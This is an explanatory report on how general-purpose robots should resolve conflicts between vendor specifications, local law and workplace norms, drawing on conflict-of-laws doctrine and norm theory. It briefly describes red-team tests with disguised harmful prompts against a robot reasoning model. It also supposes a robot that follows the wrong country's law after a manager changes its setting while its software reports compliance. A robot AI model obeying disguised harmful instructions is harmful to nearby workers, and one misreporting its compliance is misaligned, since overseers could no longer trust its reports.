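# How general-purpose robots should act when vendor rules, local law and workplace norms conflict

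## General-purpose robots at work and the rules they meet

A general-purpose robot has software that lets it do many tasks from instructions in ordinary language, in places nobody programmed it for. Most factory robots are arms of an older kind that repeat one programmed sequence of movements, usually behind a fence, until someone reprograms them. A general-purpose robot told to clear a bench can work out the steps, then clear a different bench the next day. Several companies now have these robots in warehouses, car plants and shops. Many are humanoids, with two arms, two hands and roughly human proportions.

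A general-purpose robot at work is subject to rules from three sources. Its vendor, which makes the robot or the model that runs it, writes a specification for how the robot should behave. The specification is the same at every site unless the vendor allows changes. Local law is the set of binding public rules where the robot works, including statutes, regulations and court decisions. Workplace norms are the rules that people at a site follow and expect each other to follow, whether or not they are written down. These sources can require different things at the same time, and what the robot then does depends on choices its designers made, deliberately or not.

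### How the software is layered

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published enough about its robot software for an outsider to trace how it handles an instruction. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes two models that divide the work.

The upper one is a reasoning model. It takes in text, images, video and audio and outputs text, according to the model card (a short public data sheet) for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). It produces a plan from the user's request and the camera's view of the room, then tracks progress until the task is done. It can also call tools, including Google Search and any function a developer defines (Hansen and Xu, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). It passes down a plain-language instruction for each step of the plan, an arrangement Google DeepMind (2025) described for the previous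 generation of the software.

The instruction goes to an action model, which engineers call a vision-language-action model. It takes in text, images and numbers describing the robot's posture, and outputs numbers that drive the motors. Parada gives the example of asking Apollo 2, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik, to put a watering can into a green bin on a bottom shelf. The robot walks to the table, picks up the can, carries it a few steps to the shelves and sets it in the bin. Longer tasks take several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

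A safety controller sits beneath both models. In its model card for *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), a version of the action model that runs on the robot without a network connection, Google DeepMind recommends leaving "semantic safety" to the reasoning model and collisions, balance and force to low-level controllers. It also recommends that each type of hardware have its own safety mechanisms. An example from Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, illustrates semantic safety. A humanoid that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table has hit nobody and used no excessive force, so a controller that monitors only distances and forces would not detect a problem. Detecting it requires knowing that milk can spill when the glass is on a tilted surface.

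The division is less clear in practice. Parada reports that the reasoning model can detect people nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close, which seems like a job for the lower layer. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, Google DeepMind described a similar function in the previous generation as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A deployer who needs a safety stop that will pass inspection would be unwise to rely on the reasoning model for it.

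The layering matters when rules conflict because different rules take effect in different layers. A minimum distance from people can be a number in the safety controller, which workers can't change by talking to the robot. A rule about whom the robot may film, or whose orders count, requires understanding the situation, so it has to be applied through the reasoning model. Anyone who speaks to the robot can give that model instructions, including people who mean harm. Google DeepMind tested this risk with hundreds of harmful prompts that its researchers had disguised as normal requests. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, resisted 82% of the attacks, and the newer general model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5%.

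### Why the conflict reaches the robot

People can resolve conflicts between rules before a fenced robot arm starts moving. The engineer and the safety officer can inspect every movement in its program and change any that breaks a local rule. Nobody writes out a general-purpose robot's movements in advance. The robot acts on a supervisor's spoken request, with no engineer in between to notice that the request is unlawful or that the vendor prohibits it. Whether the robot complies, refuses, asks someone or stands still depends on how its software ranks conflicting instructions.

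Perlo and colleagues point out that a security camera collects data from one fixed spot, whereas a mobile robot carries cameras and microphones wherever it goes and can gather data about people who never agreed to it. A robot can therefore fall under surveillance rules even if its only job is to fetch boxes.

The same software is also used in many places. Parada reports that the on-device model adapts to a new two-armed body after a few hours of training data, typically fewer than 200 examples. A vendor can therefore use one specification across different bodies and countries with little extra work, even though laws and workplace habits differ from site to site.

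### Where the robots work in late 2026

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial with Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz on working car production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The two countries share the European Union's regulations but have separate labour codes. Apollo 2 humanoids did a job called kitting, in which they picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in sequenced containers. The reasoning model tracked the workflow, and the action model moved the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96% of the time, but as 凤凰网 noted, Google DeepMind did not disclose how long the trial ran or how many attempts it included. The trial is evidence that a humanoid can do the job on a real line, but it is weak evidence of how reliably, because 96% could mean 24 successes in 25 attempts or 960 in 1,000.

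Other deployments have run for longer. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) describes an 11-month deployment at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where Figure AI's Figure 02 robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts before Figure AI retired them. Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic carrying boxes) at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. Sellers adds that each of these robots did one task in one controlled area, and that 100,000 totes is a small volume for a large distribution centre. A trial of Digit costs an employer about $500,000.

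GXO plans a larger rollout under an agreement with Apptronik for up to 1,000 Apollo robots over four years, Robotics & Automation News reported in *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The first deployment is planned for North America in late 2027, and the rollout depends on the robots meeting agreed productivity and safety targets in trials that start that year. Sellers cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that fewer than 20 companies will have humanoids in production in manufacturing or supply chains through 2028.

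Most humanoid robots that manufacturers have shipped are not doing productive work. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year. Over 60% went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, and about 19% to service and guidance, such as unmanned pharmacies. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, or roughly 4,000 machines worldwide between them. Sellers reports figures from the market analysts at IDC, who count close to 25,000 units, with about 30% in real-world work, up from about 16% in 2025.

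Manufacturing accounted for only about one in eight machines in Counterpoint's breakdown, but TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) links the growth to factories putting humanoids to work. The article also gives a lower count of about 19,100 units, estimated by Smart Analytics Global.

Humanoid robot shipments are still rising and passed 16,000 units in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint figures that 东方财富网 carried in *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Most of the growth was in parks, shops and other public places, where robots work among customers and passers-by who have no contract with the deployer and don't know the site's norms.

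"General-purpose" describes what the software is for, but robots don't yet do that range of work reliably. Figure tested its robots on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to them. The robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). A robot that fails at household tasks this often may also misjudge who is giving it an order, or whether a sign on the wall applies to it.

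### The parties and their rules

The vendor is often more than one company. In the Mercedes-Benz trial, Apptronik supplied the body and Google DeepMind the models, so a rule about joint force and a rule about filming could come from different firms. The deployer, Mercedes-Benz in that trial, is the business that puts the robot to work and is usually the employer of the people around it. Under GXO's "robotics as a service" agreement with Apptronik, the customer pays for the robots' work instead of buying the machines, so the vendor keeps a stake in how they behave long after delivery. Workers share the floor with the robot, and most had no part in choosing it. Regulators make and enforce the public rules, typically through separate bodies for product safety, privacy and labour. Some robots also have a remote operator, who watches the robot or takes over its controls from elsewhere, possibly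 from another country.

A specification binds the deployer as well as the robot. In the terms for its reasoning model, Google DeepMind tells users not to use it for safety-critical work, which includes healthcare, transportation and any area where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Read broadly, the last category would cover much ordinary factory work. The company also tells people who want to test its models that they are responsible for using them safely and appropriately. A vendor can therefore set the rules of conduct and, in the same documents, make the deployer responsible for much of what results.

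A robot is usually subject to more than one local law. Perlo and colleagues complain that the EU's AI Act and its machinery regulation overlap in "confusing and tangled requirements" for robots. Countries also regulate the same machine differently. In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) blocked new equipment certifications for foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids, on national security grounds (IDC, 2026). FCC chairman Brendan Carr told reporters that the ban was also meant to secure American supply chains, according to the German broadcaster DW. Chinese manufacturers built about 95% of the humanoids in IDC's count for the first half of the year, so the rule keeps new models from most of the industry out of the US market, while other countries still allow them.

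Workplace norms range from trivial customs to rules that are almost law. A crew may informally agree that nobody films in the break room, or that whoever carries the heavier load has right of way. Some norms are written into a collective agreement, which is a contract between an employer and a union or works council (a body that employees elect to represent them). In many countries, such a contract has the same force as law.

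All the legal duties here fall on people and companies. At present a court can fine a deployer or hold a vendor liable, but it can't do either to a robot. The discussion of law-deferring designs covers whether law could bind a machine directly. "The robot should stop recording" therefore means that the vendor should build the robot, and the deployer should set it up, so that it stops recording in those circumstances. Responsibility can still be hard to assign. Perlo and colleagues ask whom a patient should blame, and how the patient would collect damages, when a highly autonomous surgical robot removes a healthy organ by mistake.

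### Four cases

Four hypothetical cases serve to test the possible designs. They need only abilities that current robots have or nearly have.

- **Recording.** Under the vendor's specification, the robot's camera and microphone stay on throughout the shift, so that engineers have a log to examine after a fault. The robot goes to work at a site that forbids audio recording.
- **Idle time.** A manager tells a robot that carries parts between workstations to log the minutes for which each worker stands idle. The robot passes every station many times a day, and the camera it steers by is enough for the job.
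- **Separation.** Under the specification, the robot stops whenever a person comes within a set distance. The crew habitually steps inside that distance in the course of the work, and each time the robot stops.
- **Organiser.** The deployer receives a lawful order to hand over footage from the robot's cameras. The footage identifies the workers who are organising a union at the site.

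## When rules conflict, and which country's law applies

Two rules can differ without conflicting. If a vendor limits its robot to a slow walk in a country whose law allows a faster one, the robot can obey both by walking slowly. To check whether two rules conflict, a designer can list what the robot could do next and mark the acts that each rule permits.

### Comparing what the rules permit

Let A be the set of acts open to the robot at a given moment, including standing still and switching off. Let V be the set of acts in A that the vendor's specification permits, L the set that local law permits, and N the set that workplace norms permit. An act satisfies every rule if it belongs to the intersection of these three sets, V ∩ L ∩ N.

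Leaving workplace norms aside, suppose the law lets a robot move at up to 1.5 metres per second near people, and the vendor's specification allows up to 0.8. Every speed that the specification permits is also lawful, so the robot obeys both by following the specification. If the limits were reversed, it would obey both by following the law.

The sets of permitted actions can also overlap without either containing the other. Suppose the specification forbids loads over 15 kilograms, and fire regulations forbid carrying goods through an escape corridor. A robot has to move 24 kilograms of parts, in one load or two, through the corridor or across the yard. The specification permits two loads by either route, and the fire regulations permit one load or two across the yard, so only two loads across the yard will satisfy both. Following only the stricter source would be a mistake, because each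 source forbids something that the other allows.

Both examples are compatible differences, meaning that the rules differ but the robot can obey them all. Doing so may slow the work, since two trips across a yard take longer than one down a corridor.

In a true conflict the intersection is empty. Suppose a robot has stopped in the doorway of an escape route when the fire alarm sounds. The specification requires it to stay still while anyone is within a metre, and people are already pressing against it. The fire rules require anything blocking the route to move out of the way. Every action in V keeps the robot still and every action in L moves it, so it will break a rule whatever it does. Choosing which rule to break requires a ranking, and comparing the sets doesn't provide one.

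Standing still is a natural fallback because most rules are prohibitions, and a robot that does nothing usually violates none of them. Rules truly conflict only if at least one requires the robot to do something, such as clear an exit, keep a log or hold up a load that would otherwise fall on someone. Self-driving cars raise a similar difficulty. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, several companies design their cars to reach a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling off the road, when a car can't get a timely answer from a remote assistant. The office objects that this assumes the car can reach the roadside without the assistant's help.

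Whether two rules truly conflict can depend on their wording. In the recording case, the specification might require the microphone to be on only while the robot is working. A robot that stops work and switches off then satisfies both the specification and the site's ban on audio, although the deployer gets nothing done. If the specification requires audio for the whole shift, even when the robot is stopped, the robot cannot satisfy both. In the idle-time case, a robot that declines to log workers' idle minutes may break a specification that requires it to follow managers' orders. But if the specification exempts unlawful orders, and logging is unlawful at that site, there is no conflict.

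Checking rules in pairs can miss a conflict among three. Suppose a robot can deliver a part by the north, middle or south aisle. The specification rules out the north aisle because it has a steep ramp, the law rules out the middle one because it is an escape route, and the crew keeps the south aisle for people pushing trolleys. The robot can deliver the part while obeying any two of these rules, but not all three. It can obey all three by waiting, so there is a true conflict only if another rule requires the delivery, as one might for a first-aid kit.

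The set A also changes as the robot moves. Ten seconds before the alarm, the robot could have stopped on either side of the doorway. A planner that avoids positions from which every next move could break a rule will encounter fewer true conflicts.

### Gaps and unclear rules

Sometimes no rule covers the situation, as when two robots from different vendors meet at a narrow door and no law, specification or custom settles which goes first. A source with no relevant rule permits every act available to the robot, so it can't conflict with any other source. The robot still needs a way to choose, but not a ranking of rules. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of how law might guide the design of AI systems, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) expect such gaps to be unavoidable. One approach they describe is to build up a store of past decisions from which a system can reason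 by analogy.

In other situations a rule applies but its meaning is unclear. Suppose the law bans "recording" conversations, and the specification requires the robot to hold two seconds of sound in memory so that it can work out where a shout came from. The robot then overwrites the sound. If a two-second buffer counts as recording, V and L have nothing in common. Otherwise there is no conflict. A sensible first step is to look for an act that is lawful on every plausible reading, such as deleting the sound faster, if the specification allows it. If there is no such act, someone has to interpret the law. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could adapt lawyers' canons of interpretation, the standard principles for reading statutes, to help AI systems with ambiguous rules.

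If a designer mistakes an unclear rule for a true conflict, the robot could break a law that, properly read, it could have obeyed.

### How lawyers choose between countries

So far L has stood for a single body of law. When a robot's work touches several countries, someone has to decide which country's law L includes. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes this question from jurisdiction, or which court may hear a dispute. A German court, for example, can hear a claim and decide it under Hungarian law.

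Traditionally, the law of a place governs what happens there. That works well when everything happens in one country. When events cross a border, a territorial rule has to use a single contact, such as the place of an injury, to decide which law applies. The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges, set out such rules in its first *Restatement of the Law of Conflict of Laws*. Brainerd Currie (1963), in *The Disinterested Third State*, called the system rigid and "vastly oversimplified".

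Currie, a law professor at Duke University, proposed asking what each law was for and whether the state that made it had an interest in applying it to the people involved. He praised the New York Court of Appeals' decision in *Babcock v. Jackson*, in which a passenger sued a driver over a crash in Ontario. Ontario's "guest statute" barred people riding for free from making such claims. The court declined to apply the statute because both passenger and driver lived in New York, so Ontario had little interest in whether one could sue the other. Lawyers call this a false conflict, because the two laws differ but only one state has an interest in the matter.

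Even when both states appear to have an interest, Currie wanted judges to reconsider whether their own law needed to reach so far. In *Bernkrant v. Fowler* the Supreme Court of California declined to apply a California statute that protected estates from false claims about oral promises to make a will. Nevada had no equivalent, and the court found that the statute could serve its purpose without covering the case. If both states still had a real interest after this second look, Currie thought that a court should apply its own state's law, a suggestion he admitted was unpopular. He considered ranking the interests of equal states a political task, which courts "are not equipped to perform". He also conceded that reading a law narrowly to avoid a conflict was essentially the same job as weighing the states' interests against each other, but he preferred the narrow reading because legislators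 could more easily correct it.

In Currie's last step, a court falls back on its own law. A robot can't do this because it isn't a court and has no law of its own. While it is acting, nobody knows which country's court will examine its conduct, if any does.

Lawyers call the remaining cases true conflicts, meaning that the governments' interests clash. This is different from having no act that every law permits. Two states may both have a strong interest in a robot's speed, and the robot can satisfy both by keeping to the lower limit. Conversely, two laws may be impossible to obey together even though one of the states has no real interest in the matter. Currie's method still helps a designer at an earlier stage, because identifying a false conflict removes a law from L before anyone compares the acts that are left.

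American courts took up the idea selectively. Reppy reports in *Codifying Interest Analysis in the Torts Chapter of a New Conflicts Restatement* that many of them look for false conflicts when a rule concerns who bears a loss, and then apply the law of the state where both parties live. They treat rules that regulate conduct differently. A robot needs information about a speed limit in advance because the limit regulates its conduct, but it can work without information about a cap on damages, which affects only who pays after an accident.

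### The European rules on injuries and employment

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), known as Rome II, sets choice-of-law rules for most claims that don't arise from a contract, including injury claims. The law of the country where the damage occurs governs the claim, wherever the event that caused it took place. If the injured person and the person allegedly liable both habitually live in the same country, that country's law applies instead. An escape clause applies another country's law if the case is manifestly more closely connected with that country.

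Courts applying Rome II must also take account, where appropriate, of the safety and conduct rules in force where and when the event giving rise to liability happened (Article 17). That place is clear for a fenced machine. But if an operator in another country moves a joystick and the robot hits someone, a lawyer could argue that the event happened in either the operator's country or the factory's.

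The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008* (2008), known as Rome I, covers contracts. Under Article 8, an employer and a worker may choose which country's law governs an employment contract, but the worker keeps any protections that can't be waived under the law that would apply without that choice. That default is normally the law of the country where the worker habitually works, even during a temporary job abroad. If there is no such country, the default is the law of the country where the place of business that hired the worker is located. In either case, a court can instead apply the law of another country if the contract is more closely connected with it.

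These tests depend on a worker's history as well as on where the worker is today. *Working in several countries* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises the court's *Locatrans* judgment about a lorry driver whom a Luxembourg company hired in 2002 under Luxembourg law. The driver's work gradually shifted towards France before the company ended the employment in 2014. The court held that the habitual place of work couldn't identify a country when it had moved during the employment, so the starting point was Luxembourg, where the company had hired the driver. The French courts could still find a closer connection with France, taking into account the driver's latest place of work and the duty to pay French social security contributions. The case concerned the Rome Convention, an earlier treaty with similar rules. Two people loading the same pallet beside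 a robot can therefore have contracts governed by different countries' laws, which the robot can't determine by observing them.

Some rules apply whatever law governs the contract. Article 9 of Rome I calls these "overriding mandatory provisions" and limits them to rules that a country regards as crucial to its public interests. A court always applies those of its own country. It may also give effect to those of the country where the contract has to be performed, if they make performance unlawful. A vendor and a deployer could choose Californian law and still find that a German court won't enforce a clause requiring the robot to do something that one of these German provisions forbids.

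Rome I doesn't cover administrative matters. A labour inspector visiting a plant enforces the rules of the inspector's own country, regardless of what the contracts provide. For a robot's conduct on the factory floor, this territorial enforcement matters more than most choice-of-law rules.

### Posted worker or imported machine

When a company sends an employee to work in another EU country for a limited time, the employee is a posted worker. The European Union's *Directive 96/71/EC* (1996) entitles posted workers to certain core terms of the host country, whatever law governs their contracts. These include maximum working hours and minimum rest, paid leave, pay, health and safety, and equal treatment. After 12 months, or 18 if the employer gives reasons for an extension, nearly all the host country's employment terms apply. An employer can't restart this period by replacing one posted worker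 with another who does the same task at the same place. Any terms more favourable to the worker still apply.

A robot sent abroad is in some ways like a posted worker. It arrives with its sender's rules, works at someone else's site and may leave when the contract ends. Under a robotics-as-a-service agreement, the customer pays for the robot's work much as it would pay an agency for temporary staff. The EU's Posted Workers Directive also suggests a workable structure for the rules. The vendor's specification would still apply abroad, but a core of host-country rules would apply from the first day. The specification could go further than that core wherever it protects people better.

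The comparison does not hold legally, though. The directive applies only when the sender employs the worker, and the host country's law defines who counts as a worker. No robot currently has such an employment relationship. The directive is also meant to protect workers sent abroad, through rights such as paid leave that a robot does not need. The people who need protection are mostly local workers, whom local law already covers. Waiting 12 months before applying most host-country rules would also make no sense for a robot, because it could injure someone as soon as it starts work.

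EU law treats a robot from outside the EU as an imported machine. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which is due to replace the older machinery directive in January 2027, defines the importer as the person or company established in the EU that places the product on the EU market. If a machine complies with the regulation, member states may not keep it out on grounds the regulation covers. They may set their own rules to protect workers while a machine is in use, as long as those rules don't allow changes to the machine that are incompatible with the regulation. Design requirements are therefore the same across the EU, but rules for use can vary by country. Germany could require more training than Hungary does for people who work near a humanoid, but neither could require a compliant robot's safety controller to be redesigned.

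General-purpose robots do not quite fit this category. The regulation's main definition of machinery refers to parts "joined together for a specific application", but these robots are sold as having no single application. The regulation also treats some unforeseen changes, including digital ones, as "substantial modifications" if they create a new hazard or increase an existing risk and require new protective measures. A deployer that rewrites a robot's behaviour to suit local custom could therefore make a substantial modification without changing the hardware.

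The people who accompany the robot can still be posted workers. When a supplier's specialists take no more than eight days to install goods it has sold, the host country's health and safety rules apply to them, but its rules on pay and paid leave don't.

### One robot in four countries

Robots already work across borders. Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines* quotes a report by the news site Rest of World on robots that restock shelves in more than 300 Tokyo shops. Telexistence, a Tokyo company, designs the robots, which run on platforms from Nvidia and Microsoft. About 60 people in Manila monitor them and use a headset and joysticks to take over when one drops a can.

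Suppose a similar robot works in a German warehouse. Its reasoning model runs on servers in Ireland, its vendor is American and its remote operator works in Manila. No single country's law covers everything, so which law applies depends on the issue. The table assumes that any dispute reaches a court in the EU.

| Issue | Law that probably applies | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and distance from people | German workplace rules and EU product rules | Little, while the robot stays in Germany |
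| A warehouse worker's injury claim | German, as the place of injury | A home country that the worker shares with the person liable, or a closer link elsewhere |
| Warehouse workers' employment protections | German, for those who habitually work there | A posting from another country |
| The operator's employment contract | Philippine | A closer link with another country |
| The contract between vendor and deployer | The law they chose | Overriding German rules |
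| Claims over leaked footage | Unsettled | Where the people filmed live, or where the leak happened |

The law that applies to a remote operator is less certain than it looks. *Cross-Border Remote Workers and the Virtual Place of Work* (2025) confirms that, under Rome I, a person hired to work remotely from home normally comes under the law of the country where they live. But in 2020 a Dutch court applied the law of England and Wales to a woman who worked from the Netherlands for a London company, partly because she had moved for family reasons and the company did no business in the Netherlands. The chapter argues that courts should rethink the place of work now that so much work is virtual, but it finds that higher courts still define it by territory. An operator in Manila whose robot is lifting boxes in Germany would test that approach further.

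The harm from leaked footage has no obvious location. *Party Autonomy in Determining the Law Applicable to Non-contractual Obligations* (2026) reports that European lawyers have placed the damage where the person in the data habitually lives, though the text of the law doesn't specify this and the damage could instead be placed where the leak occurred. Under Japanese law, the question is decided case by case. Separate rules on moving personal data across borders also apply.

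Kolt and colleagues list places that could determine which law an AI system follows, including where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer and user are, and where the people affected by its actions are. For a robot's physical conduct, the best default is the law of the place where the robot is. That place is easier to identify than where a chatbot operates, and the people the robot could physically injure are nearby. Server location is a poor guide because a cloud company could move the reasoning model from Ireland to Finland overnight without changing anything on the warehouse floor. Following an American developer's home law would bring American workplace rules into a German warehouse, where the inspector wouldn't accept them. A deployer's head office may also be far from the site. When the effects travel, as they do with footage, the location of the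 people affected matters more.

The person advising a robot may know a different country's rules. Senator Markey's office found that half of the remote assistants at Waymo, the self-driving car company, work overseas and need a local driving licence, not an American one. The cars must still follow American traffic law. The office's report also describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from an assistant, but it doesn't establish where that assistant was or what licence they held.

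### What geolocation can settle

Kolt and colleagues suggest that an AI system could find the relevant country from real-time location data, information about its user or deployer, and legal agreements, then consult a regularly updated database of that country's law. Location is easy to establish for a robot that works at one site every day. The deployer can enter the address at installation, which is safer than inferring the country from a network connection that may run through another one. The address determines which workplace safety rules apply and, in most cases, which law covers injuries. Where states or regions make their own laws, the system needs to identify the state or region as well as the country.

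A satellite fix doesn't show where a worker habitually works, how long a posting has lasted, which collective agreement covers the site or which law the parties to a contract chose. It also can't identify a false conflict, since that depends on each law's purpose. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* warns that AI systems may struggle with tests that give judges discretion, such as habitual residence and the place of damage, and that dividing the job among several AI agents doesn't remove the need to interpret those tests. The warning dates from August 2025, and models have improved greatly since. Better reasoning helps a model interpret the law, but it can't supply facts held in a personnel file or determine in advance how a judge will use that discretion.

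Kolt and colleagues ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which country's law an AI system follows. If the vendor ships a table matching places to rules, its lawyers will in effect make many of these decisions before any court does. If a site manager can edit the robot's country setting, a manager in Germany could select a country with weaker rules on logging workers' idle time, and the robot would follow the wrong law while its software reported that it was complying.

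## What authority workplace norms have

Setting the right country doesn't cover the rules a crew makes for itself. The set N in the comparison above contained the acts that workplace norms permit, and it gave every norm the same weight. But a crew may expect newcomers both to greet everyone at the start of a shift and to keep quiet about a broken guard rail. A designer needs a reason to have the robot follow the first norm and ignore the second.

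### What makes a rule a social norm

In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms as rules for situations where people's interests partly conflict but they could all gain by cooperating. Such a rule is a social norm in a group, such as a crew, if enough members know that it applies and prefer to follow it provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to. Some members also need to believe that others might reward or punish them.

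Each worker at a shared workbench would like to find it tidy and leave it messy. If C is tidying and D is leaving a mess, with the worker's own choice first, a selfish worker ranks the outcomes DC > CC > DD > CD. This is the ranking in game theory's prisoner's dilemma, and a worker who holds it leaves a mess whatever anyone else does. A worker who follows a tidying norm, and whose two expectations are met, ranks the outcomes CC > DD > DC > CD, and so wants to tidy if others do and leave a mess if they don't.

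Suppose those four outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the norm-follower, and p is the chance that the next person at the bench tidies up. Tidying is worth 3p on average, and leaving a mess is worth p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − p, so tidying is better when p is above one half. If six of the ten other people who use the bench tidy up, p is 0.6 and the worker tidies. If three robots that never tidy also use the bench, and the worker counts them, p falls to 6/13, or about 0.46, and the worker stops tidying. The scores are invented, and workers might not count robots at all, but the example shows how a robot could weaken a good norm by ignoring it.

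Many regular patterns of behaviour aren't norms. Bicchieri notes that people in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect each other to, but this is a collective habit, since they would wear coats anyway because of the cold.

A robot would have trouble telling a norm from a shared habit by watching. If it saw everyone wearing coats, it might infer a rule. It could also miss real norms, because when people obey a prohibition there is nothing to observe. Bicchieri cites an anthropologist's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that neighbours couldn't offer help and put them in debt. The norm of returning favours shaped their behaviour even though nobody was seen returning one. Asking works better than watching, and Bicchieri's definition suggests asking workers whether they would still do something if the rest of the crew stopped.

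In *Social Norms and Social Practices*, John Lawless objects to accounts such as Bicchieri's that define norms by individuals' attitudes, because they treat the attitudes as more basic than the norms. Even if he is right, people's expectations are still useful evidence of which norms a workplace has.

### Habits, orders and agreements

Employees have usually agreed in their contracts to carry out a manager's lawful instructions, so an order can bind one person regardless of what coworkers expect of each other or whether anyone else has received it. The manager can cancel the order the next day, whereas a social norm lasts as long as enough people expect each other to follow it.

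A collective agreement is written, dated and signed. Workers' representatives negotiated it, so the people it covers had some say in its terms, which may include terms about robots. Where the agreement has legal force, its terms belong in L, the set of lawful acts, rather than in N. The deployer should enter them when it installs the robot.

A workplace habit may reflect only who has power. If agency staff at a warehouse always wait while permanent staff use the goods lift, they may be doing so out of politeness, or because someone swore at the last agency worker who went first. Bicchieri points out that one group can impose a norm on another, whose members mostly comply out of fear of punishment or hope of reward. A robot that learned this pattern from video might give way to permanent staff and push in ahead of agency staff, which would help enforce a ranking that the agency staff never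 accepted.

Even without threats, compliance is poor evidence of approval. In studies between 1994 and 2000, Morrison, Robinson and Rousseau examined what workers believe they and their employers owe each other, and found that gaps were common between the norms people followed at work and what they thought of those norms. Bicchieri describes how such a gap can last. If many women in a community dislike wearing a veil but don't know that others feel the same, each may take the others' compliance as a sign of conviction and keep complying herself. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

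### Business ethics across cultures

Business ethicists have dealt with a similar problem, in which a manager works in a country whose standards differ from the company's. Thomas Donaldson's article *Values in Tension* (1996) rejects both copying local practice and applying home rules everywhere. As Andrew Stark summarises it in *Inverting Donaldson's Framework* (2015), the article distinguishes conflicts of relative development, where norms differ because the two countries are at different stages of economic development, from conflicts of culture, where norms differ for cultural reasons.

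Donaldson gives managers one test for conflicts of relative development and another for conflicts of culture. In a conflict of relative development, the manager asks whether people at home would accept the practice if their country were at the same stage of development. They might accept a hot, noisy workshop if the alternative were no workshop. In a conflict of culture, the practice is permissible only if the company can't do business successfully there without it and it violates no core human value. These values are respect for human dignity, respect for basic rights, and good citizenship.

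Suppose a vendor's specification forbids its robot to accept gifts for the deployer, but a supplier's staff expect visitors to take a box of sweets. If refusing would end the relationship, the robot may accept the sweets, since they violate no core value. Requiring that business depend on a practice makes sense only when home standards condemn the practice. Hardly any business depends on a robot greeting people at the start of a shift, but the greeting doesn't need to meet that requirement because no specification is likely to forbid it.

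Donaldson also developed a broader theory, integrative social contracts theory, with Thomas Dunfee. Their *Precis for Ties that Bind* (2000) describes unspoken "contracts" that bind industries, companies and economic systems into moral communities, and a deeper universal contract that overrides them.

The universal contract is a thought experiment about the terms that people of all nations would accept for doing business together. Donaldson and Dunfee assume that these people have deep moral convictions and want to be free to join different economic communities. Such people would leave each community some "moral free space" to make its own rules, because nobody can work out the right rules for a trade without knowing it in detail. They would also limit those rules by what Donaldson and Dunfee call hypernorms, which are principles basic enough to judge every local norm by. Freeman and Harris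 (2009) explain that the theory is meant to let local norms vary without becoming relativist.

A local norm is "authentic" if most members of the community follow and approve of it, and if members are free to object and to leave. An authentic norm binds the members if and only if it is compatible with the hypernorms. The freedom to object and to leave is hard to guarantee on a factory floor. A worker whose visa depends on the job can't easily leave, and one who would lose shifts for complaining can't easily object. The custom at the goods lift would probably not meet either condition.

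Authentic norms from different communities can still conflict. Donaldson and Dunfee offer six priority rules for these cases:

- If the matter stays within one community and does no significant harm to outsiders, follow that community's norms.
- If a community has its own norm for settling such conflicts, use it, again provided that outsiders don't suffer.
- Give more weight to norms from larger or more global communities.
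- Put norms that the economic system needs, such as honest accounting, ahead of norms that could damage it.
- Look for a pattern among the competing norms, and favour a norm that fits it.
- Prefer a precise norm to a vague one.

These rules are guides to judgment, and they can conflict. If a worldwide industry standard requires robots to announce themselves aloud when they enter a room, and a crew keeps its rest room silent, the first rule supports the crew's practice and the third supports the industry standard. A robot couldn't use the list to settle such a conflict unless someone had first decided how much weight to give each rule.

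### Who decides what counts as a hypernorm

Donaldson and Dunfee never drew up a settled list of hypernorms, and critics have called the idea vague. They responded by looking for convergence among religions, philosophies and cultures. Their book *Ties That Bind* (1999) lists kinds of evidence, including the laws of many countries, global industry standards and the teachings of major religions. If two or more kinds support a principle, a manager should presume it is a hypernorm until someone shows otherwise.

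A company could apply that test, but it's unclear whether convergence makes a principle a hypernorm or is only evidence that it is one. If convergence makes it one, then a prejudice that most of the world once shared would have qualified. If convergence is only evidence, the theory still has to explain where a hypernorm gets its authority.

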